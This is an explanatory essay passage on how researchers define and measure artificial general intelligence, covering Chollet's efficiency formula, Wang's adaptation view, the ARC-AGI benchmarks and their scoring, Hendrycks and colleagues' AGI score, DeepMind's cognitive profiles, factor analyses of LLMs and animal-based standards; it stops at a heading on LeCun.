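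Chollet is also warier of simplicity than Legg and Hutter are. He imagines a program that learns to label points on a line from two examples, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits both is "true above zero". If the next point, −0.1, is true, this rule mislabels it, while a longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The shortest program that fits past examples therefore isn't always the best at handling new ones. This doesn't refute the preference for simple explanations, since a different third point could favour the short rule.

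The formula still uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. Such tests require, for example, knowing what the machine and the people each started with and how much practice each had, so that the comparison is fair.

### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Pei Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is older than both formulas. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that a system under this condition is finite, is open and works in real time. A finite system has limited memory and limited time to think. An open system must handle tasks that nobody specified before it was built. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), "adaptation" refers more to effort than to outcome, so a system can fail and still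 be intelligent if it makes the fullest use of what it has.

Legg and Hutter use an example to show why success alone doesn't measure intelligence. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes every time, but in that round the man shoots anyone who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, yet yes was the intelligent choice given what the players knew. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, nevertheless suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more than he allows, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

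Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's skill from its intelligence. If *S*(*t*) is the system's ability to solve problems at time *t*, then intelligence is closer to *S*′(*t*), the rate at which that ability grows. An ordinary program's ability stays constant. A typical machine-learning system's ability rises during training and then levels off, while an adaptive system's ability keeps rising. Wang thinks people confuse skill with intelligence because humans, unlike computer systems, start with similar abilities, so an adult's skill is a rough guide to how quickly they learned.

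This is close to Chollet's view, but the result depends on whether improvement is measured against time or experience. OpenAI Five improved quickly in calendar time but extremely slowly per game played. Wang refers to growth over time in some places and growth with experience in others.

Legg and Hutter reject Wang's condition about resources as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent. They also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. This example is a good argument against defining intelligence as ability divided by resources. Legg and Hutter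 agree that efficiency matters, but treat it as a separate goal for AI research.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sides with Wang and proposes a standard for AGI, an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance looking for new knowledge against using what it already has. He counts both the data and the energy a system needs to adapt.

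Bennett also objects that Legg and Hutter, and Chollet after them, treat intelligence as a property of software, when a system's success also depends on its hardware and the surrounding world, including the people who decide what success is. He instead compares whole systems, and counts one as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it leaves many systems unranked. For example, neither of two robots is more adaptable if one can cook, the other can sew, and neither can do both. The standard of a scientist is also demanding, since most people never plan an experiment and we don't usually doubt their general intelligence.

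### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a test along with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with, for example that objects don't suddenly vanish. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

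ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts how machines caught up on these puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%. Ordinary LLMs did poorly on the puzzles even as they improved at nearly everything else. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the first LLMs to make real progress.

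ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids, but its puzzles required several steps of reasoning and took people about 300 seconds each. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize suspects that some of the progress on the first two tests came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. Its paper describes how a developer could have a model invent such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, repeating the process millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had therefore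 probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, whether or not Google intended this.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which ARC Prize keeps private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go".

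The test is meant to cover four components of what ARC Prize calls agentic intelligence. The first is exploration, since the player learns how a game works only by trying things. The second is modelling, which means turning what the player observes into an understanding that predicts what will happen next. The third is goal-setting, which means working out what to aim for without being told. The fourth is planning and execution, which means reaching that goal and changing course when something unexpected happens. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

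For the human comparison, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The human score of 100% in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people could solve every game, not that everyone solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of the 14 players of another did.

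To score a level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at 50 actions, five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last is worth five times as much as the first. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but the bonus can't make up for levels it doesn't complete.

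The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median after finding that one lucky run could set a baseline that reflected chance more than reasoning. But the median covers only people who completed the level. In the game that two of 14 people finished, the "median human" on the last level is based on those two, so a system that matches it does better than most of the people who tried.

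### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the official leaderboard, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.4%, GPT-5.4 had 0.2% and Grok 4.20 had 0.1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, the next from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the analysis, the models often identified what a key did without working out what it was for. GPT-5.5 treated one unfamiliar game as a version of Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. The first level was easy enough to win in 37 actions despite this mistake, but the model made no progress on the second.

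Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on the test in one run with the provider's harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning. In that run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It scored much lower with ARC Prize's standard harness. Mowshowitz gives the November results for the two newest models.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
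|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to finish the games but still take more actions than people, because they would need far more exploration. Astra's notes used a compact shorthand it invented for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. This may be how it kept track.

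The best models now learn these games at least as efficiently as people do, by ARC Prize's own measure. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because its definition covers *any* skill a person can acquire, and the games are small and predictable and have a definite end. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Wang criticized the original puzzles for all being visual, and the games are too. Someone who quickly masters an unfamiliar video game may be slow to learn Italian or how to calm an angry customer.

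A developer could also try to raise a system's score by preparing it for this kind of game. ARC Prize tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with knowledge of some of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The private games therefore differ from the public ones, and ARC Prize tries to discount systems prepared specially for the test. As with the Remote Labor Index, though, keeping the games secret doesn't stop a company from training on similar material.

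### What efficiency should count

Efficiency is a ratio, and people who define intelligence by it disagree about what to divide by. Chollet's formula uses information, but he lists computing, time, energy and risk as alternatives. ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions, which the paper describes as an "opinionated decision". Counting actions makes sense because it works equally well for brains and computers, and a system can't get a high score by trying everything. In real life, each action may also use up resources or go wrong.

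But ARC Prize doesn't count a model's reasoning or its internal use of tools, so a system that considered a million possibilities before each move would score the same as one that chose the same moves immediately. Similarly, a chess computer makes no more moves than a grandmaster, but few people would say it finds good moves as efficiently.

Cost is a partial measure of that thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 a session, which comes to $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Per game attempted, a person was around 20 times cheaper or more. But people often failed, and at their 42% success rate on the public games, each completed game cost about $35, a tenth of Astra's price. The price of running AI is also falling quickly relative to wages, so this comparison will probably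 soon be out of date.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't always cost more, either. On the standard harness, Astra's run at medium effort cost $48,000 and scored 38.6%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%. The maximum-effort run presumably cost less because it wasted fewer turns.

ARC Prize considers the brain's energy use a closer comparison than the fee, which mostly pays for a person's time and willingness to take part. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 0.6 cents as electricity, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's bill is about half a million times that. This overstates the difference because it compares the full price of using a commercial model with only the electricity cost of running a brain. A fair comparison would use the electricity cost for both, but ARC Prize doesn't give Astra's.

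None of these figures includes the training before the test, and Joscha Bach's criticism of today's models is partly that they needed so much text. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and trained on far less text, yet would learn and reason much better. Astra falls well short of that standard, no matter how few actions it takes.

Chollet's 2019 paper gives this complaint some support. He wrote that developers shouldn't use a test based on human core knowledge for systems that start with more extensive priors, and an LLM starts with far more than any newborn. His formula is more lenient, because it counts only information relevant to the task against a system. When Astra plays an unfamiliar game, its knowledge of French history counts almost nothing against it. Its knowledge of how thousands of other video games work might count a good deal,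 although that kind of knowledge misled GPT-5.5 into interpreting an unrelated game as Breakout. Nobody has measured how much of Astra's training was relevant, and doing so would be very hard for a model trained on much of the Internet.

Bach's standard may also be too strict because developers train a model only once, and it can then learn any number of new tasks. The more tasks it learns, the smaller each task's share of the original training data. Similarly, when an adult learns a board game in ten minutes, we call her a quick learner without counting the twenty years she spent growing up.

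## Defining AGI by the full range of human mental abilities

Some researchers would call a system AGI only if it had the full range of a human adult's mental abilities, such as learning a board game in ten minutes, recognising a friend's voice on the phone and remembering what the two of them argued about last week. They use humans as the standard because humans are the one example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts, though a few researchers deny that even humans are general. Psychologists have also spent more than a century testing people's abilities and working out how to divide them, so these researchers don't have to invent a list from scratch.

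A list of abilities can also help explain failures. When an agent on the Remote Labor Index delivers a floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch, the score doesn't show whether the agent misread the drawing or lost track of the instructions, but separate tests of vision and memory might.

### How psychologists sort mental abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. But scores on some tests are more closely correlated than others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a lot of history, but may not be quick at puzzles.

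Psychologists analyze such patterns using factor analysis, which starts with the correlations between test scores. Two tests have a correlation of 1 if people's scores on them rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other. Psychologists then look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced all the correlations.

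Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, picture puzzles and number puzzles. A test's "loading" on a factor is how closely it follows that factor. If *g* were the only factor, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, so if all four tests had a loading of 0.7, every pair would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Now suppose that vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, as do the two kinds of puzzle, while every other pair correlates at 0.49. *g* alone can't explain the two higher correlations, so we need another factor for what the two knowledge tests share, and another for what the puzzles share.

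Raymond Cattell called two factors of this kind crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while knowledge peaks later and holds up for longer, as Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) recount in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. This difference suggests that the split is more than a statistical convenience.

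The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Cattell and the later psychologists John Horn and John Carroll, draws on the results of many such studies to arrange mental abilities in three levels. *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and working memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, are at the bottom. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow the theory, although psychologists still dispute parts of it.

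Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If everyone got the same score on a test, that test couldn't correlate with anything.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the theory into a test for machines. The group of 33 includes Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote one of the replies to the claim in Nature that AGI had arrived. The group defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They adapt the theory's broad abilities into ten components, each worth up to 10 of 100 points.

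| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

They leave out touch and physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of a system's sensors and motors. They also leave out specialised job skills, so the score isn't meant to predict how much work the system could automate.

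Each component consists of narrower abilities worth a few points each, with sample tasks and often a pass mark. Science, for example, is worth two of the general knowledge points. A model earns both points by getting the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology in the Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils can take for university credit.

Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, is worth four of the points for reasoning. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. A model takes it once in words and once in pictures, and each time earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people or two for reaching the 90th. GPT-5 got two of the four points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models score 15 to 40 points better when they get the puzzles in words. They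 suspect that the models' remaining trouble is with seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them.

To test memory storage, the tester might teach the model a made-up cipher, show it a phone number or have it read a 3,000-word story. After the model has had other experiences, typically 48 hours' worth, the tester opens a new session with external tools switched off and asks about the material.

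Some pass marks allow no partial credit. A model gets four points for not making things up if, without searching the Internet, it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% and got no points, the same score it would have got at half that rate.

These pass marks are set at different levels, so they don't describe any one person. The top Advanced Placement grade often puts a pupil in roughly the best fifth of those who took the exam. Full marks for induction require a place in the best tenth of the population, while the speed tests require only an average score for a well-educated adult. A perfect score also requires multivariate calculus and the ability to produce short videos, which people can't do without a camera or software. Very few well-educated adults would reach 100%, and Hendrycks and colleagues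 accept that this score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree.

The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train on the test, because graders can reword a question or switch to a better benchmark. It also means two careful graders can give the same model different scores.

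GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's. A third of the gain came from vision and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model scored anything for memory storage. An LLM's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it can use what it has seen in the current session but retains none of it for the next. Khoja and Hiscott thought that closing this gap would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, while ordinary engineering could close the others. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

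The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 appear to be the last ones published, since the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only those two models in August 2026. These scores are a poor guide to today's systems. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", which means inferring a hidden rule from feedback and noticing when it changes. GPT-6.2 Astra, with the provider's harness, has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a related challenge. A newer model would probably score well above 57%, but it's less clear how it would do on memory storage.

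### What a single zero should cost

The total is a plain average, so strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% by getting full marks on nine components and zero on memory storage. They warn that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" despite its high total, and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

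A stricter alternative is the geometric mean. We multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, instead of adding them and dividing by ten:

arithmetic mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) ÷ 10

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the system that scored 90% now scores 0. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/*s* for each score, is harsher still on low scores. Here is how a system with full marks on nine components would do on each:

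| Score on the tenth component | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that mental abilities depend on one another, so a generally intelligent system must be at least adequate at all of them. Fourati's measure uses a formula that includes all three means as special cases:

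*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

This is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for its total is a point higher) to 24%.

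These results depend on an arbitrary choice of what number replaces a score of zero. A true zero would reduce half of the curve to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would raise the same model's geometric mean to about 39%. As the table shows, the stricter means are most sensitive to scores near zero, where it is hardest to distinguish a tiny ability from none.

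A zero on one ability should not always rule out general intelligence. A deaf mathematician who uses sign language might score zero on auditory processing, and therefore zero overall by the geometric mean, though she is clearly generally intelligent. A complete inability to form new memories is more serious because it affects almost anything that takes longer than a day. None of these formulas accounts for how some abilities depend on others.

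The choice of formula affects how far a system appears to be from AGI but not what counts as AGI, because a system with full marks on all ten components scores 100% under any of these averages.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues, who see their framework as building on the earlier Levels of AGI grid, divide human cognition into ten faculties and don't calculate an overall score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the eight at once.

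The list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments, so it divides abilities differently from CHC theory. It treats knowledge of facts as part of memory, for example, and reading as part of perception. Speed isn't a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it.

Their protocol has three stages. Researchers first test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They should keep the tasks private so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, they give a large sample of adults the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. In the resulting profile, a system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th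 for attention.

The example profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, because good tests for much of its list of abilities don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. When they announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues added executive functions to the gaps and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of all five abilities.

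The two frameworks compare machines with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues use fixed pass marks, which together describe an imaginary, very accomplished adult. Burnell and colleagues would instead test real adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a better way to find out what "human level" means, but it costs much more because it means testing many people on every task.

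They also differ on averaging, though less than it seems. Burnell and colleagues never average across faculties, but they still have to combine the tasks within each one, and a serious weakness can disappear there too. Fourati shows this happening in the other framework, where GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for reasoning despite its zero for adaptation. A geometric mean with the same weights would have given it 19%.

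Hendrycks and colleagues set a clear pass mark of 100%. Burnell and colleagues set none, but they say a system above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Most people would fall short of this level, even though it seems to require only slightly better than average ability. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, one person in 11 would be.

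### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may not differ in the same ways. Several researchers have examined this by running factor analyses on LLMs, treating each model as one test-taker.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the figure was 65.6%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five benchmarks, it was 90%. Psychologists typically attribute 40–60% of the variation in people's cognitive test scores to *g*, the general factor of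 intelligence.

Models vary enormously in size, which could itself produce a general factor, so this may be weaker evidence for general intelligence in machines than it looks. A general factor would also appear if we gave the same tests to children aged from four to eighteen, because the older ones would do better at nearly everything. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that, across 54 models, the main component of cognitive test scores correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of model size. That component accounted for only 39% of the variation, so the size of the general factor seems to depend heavily on which tests the researchers choose.

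A general factor doesn't show that models have the same separate abilities beneath it as people do. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) contrasts an earlier analysis that found three broad factors with another dominated by a single factor, then divides the abilities more finely than either. In *CogBattery*, tasks that correlated in people correlated less in models, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further and claims that a general factor in LLMs has nothing in common with human *g*, which is more than the evidence supports.

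The same test can measure different things in people and machines. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same box twice. Eleven people scored 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a hard one. They were almost perfect when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty was in remembering what they had done. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures because they had trouble using information they had been given.

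Hendrycks and colleagues use CHC theory as a checklist of what people can do, so they don't need machines to have the same structure as people. They explicitly decline to treat reasoning puzzles as a strong measure of a model's overall intelligence, although such puzzles predict how people do on other tests. This is a good reply, but it loses much of what makes IQ tests practical. A psychologist can test a person on a few abilities and make a fair guess about the rest. With a machine, a grader has to test each ability separately, because success at Raven's matrices may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

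### Equal weights

Weighting all abilities equally is hard to defend as a claim about intelligence. Speed counts for as much as reasoning in the AGI score, and judging whether a chord sounds dissonant counts for about as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights out of "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most in AI, and that other weights could be reasonable.

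Different weights would change the total, but not drastically. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weight of working memory, memory storage and vision instead would lower it to 50%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* partly defends the framework against the charge that it is arbitrary. The ten components come from a theory that psychologists developed before anyone applied it to AI, so a company can't make its model pass by dropping the components it does badly on. This defence covers the list of components, but not the weights or the pass marks, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose themselves.

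### Workarounds

A system that lacks a human ability may be able to work around the gap. LLMs can make up for their lack of lasting memory by rereading a long record of what has happened, and for unreliable recall by searching the Internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and doesn't work for jobs that take weeks, and that looking up facts can't replace learning from experience.

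They may be right, but this is a prediction about results, and we could test it by letting a system keep its notes and seeing how it does after a month. If it did as well as a colleague with a good memory, it would be hard to explain why the notes should disqualify it. It's also unclear what counts as a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason in writing before it answers, which arguably also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness elsewhere.

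Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems, and they ask how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever kind of memory it uses. By that standard, the shorthand notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during ARC-AGI-3 could count as memory. But they recognise that if a system can search the Internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They would give people the same tools, which makes the comparison with humans fairer but doesn't separate remembering from searching.

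### Human strengths and blind spots

Both lists describe what people can do, so they may include abilities that a machine doesn't need and omit abilities that only a machine has. In the AGI score, a model that knows far more than any person gets the same 10 points for knowledge as one that just meets the standard. This cap is reasonable in a definition of human-level AI, and it prevents extra knowledge from making up for a poor memory in the total. The sample questions are also in English and partly about American culture. In one, the tester plays the start of "White Christmas" and stops just before the word "Christmas".

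Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines. They also point out that machines already have abilities people lack, such as measuring distance with lasers, and that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They call their list a starting point and say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to success at real tasks.

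A list drawn from mental tests can also miss abilities that people take for granted. Factor analysis can't find an ability that everyone has to the same degree, and adults hardly differ in knowing that a cup will fall if they push it off a table. Hendrycks and colleagues include some such abilities anyway, such as judging whether the events in a short video are physically possible. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models in October 2025 did only slightly better than chance at this.

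## Taking animal intelligence as the standard

Some researchers think AI should begin with the abilities people share with other animals and leave the distinctively human ones for later. A squirrel leaping for a thin branch, for example, can judge how far away the branch is and whether it will hold, without being taught physics. These researchers often compare AI with animals, saying, for instance, that the best AI still isn't as smart as a cat.

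Comparing AI to animals can mean several things. Animal-level ability may be only a milestone that AI will pass on the way to human level. It may be a necessary part of AGI, so that a system without it wouldn't qualify however good it was at law or chemistry. Or general intelligence may *consist of* what animals have, with language and mathematics as late additions. People often confuse these claims, but accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the others. For example, most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl, so crawling is a common milestone without being necessary for walking or part of what walking is.

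*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) treats animals mainly as a milestone and a guide for research, not as a definition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the paper's 27 authors, also considers a cat's grasp of the physical world necessary for human-level AI. Hugo Latapie thinks the common sense of animals is necessary too, though for what he calls "autonomy" rather than AGI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, comes closest to defining intelligence as animal intelligence.

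### The argument from evolution

The case for starting with animals owes a lot to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Zador and colleagues quote his description of abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He thought it worked only because it rested on much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of how to perceive and move. Their own argument builds on this:

1. Animals have been evolving the abilities to perceive, move and learn from experience for more than 500 million years.
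2. Abstract reasoning is very recent and depends on those older abilities.
3. The longer evolution took to produce an ability, the harder it is to build.
4. Most of the work of building general AI therefore lies in matching animals, and the step from there to human level is much smaller.

Zador and colleagues don't state step 3 explicitly, but their conclusion doesn't follow without it. The difference in time is certainly enormous, since abstract thought has existed for only about 0.02% of the 500 million years.

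Zador and colleagues also argue that the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations, already exist in the circuits that animals use for sensing and moving. A human driver who has never seen a crate fall off a lorry still knows to avoid it, and knows that an empty plastic bag blowing across the road is harmless. The researchers think a self-driving car would recognise the crate as dangerous only if it had trained on similar accidents, and might then try hard to avoid the bag.

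If animal intelligence is the right standard, that is convenient for neuroscientists, who already have a lot of data on the brains and behaviour of mice, rats and monkeys.

### The embodied Turing test

Turing's imitation game tests conversation, so Zador and colleagues propose a version that tests behaviour in the physical world. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes this "embodied Turing test" if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species has its own test, which might require an artificial beaver to build a dam or an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

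Researchers would build artificial worms first, then flies, fish, rodents and primates, reusing what they learned from each species to build the next. Almost all animals can move towards food and away from danger, so this ability is the foundation. More advanced skills include combining sight with smell, returning to a remembered place, and weighing a possible meal against a possible threat. Even worms can do some of this, but fish and mammals do it in more elaborate ways. To score an artificial animal, researchers could compare its behaviour with detailed records of real animals' behaviour. They could do much of the testing in simulated bodies with realistic muscles, tendons and paws.

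Zador and colleagues suggest that once a system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, even humans, "may be straightforward". They infer this from how quickly animals evolve the skills they need in new environments. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because adapting to a new lake or forest is a much smaller change than acquiring language.

The test also rewards resemblance, a weakness it shares with Turing's game. A robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail if it didn't behave like a beaver. An artificial animal would also have to copy behaviour that isn't intelligent. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives the example of digging wasps, which measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. A wasp interrupted partway through has to start the whole sequence again. A perfect artificial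 wasp would have to do the same, so passing the test for a simple animal might show good control of a body without any of the flexibility that Zador and colleagues are looking for.

### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton gave his version of the argument in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he called language "a small veneer on the surface".

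Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He told Patel that "squirrels don't go to school," meaning that nobody shows them the right answers. Throughout its life, a squirrel senses, acts and gets good or bad results, and it learns to act in ways that bring better ones. Its knowledge amounts to predictions about what will happen next, which it can check against what does happen.

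An LLM learns what people said in many different situations. Sutton argued that it has no goal in the outside world and no way to find out whether it said the right thing. Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model can't be surprised in the sense that matters, because it doesn't change when the prediction is wrong.

The squirrel remark was about understanding human intelligence, but in the later interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel recalled it as a claim that a squirrel would be "most of the way to AGI". These claims differ because someone might build a machine as clever as a squirrel without understanding why it worked, or understand squirrels perfectly without being able to build one.

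### LeCun's cat

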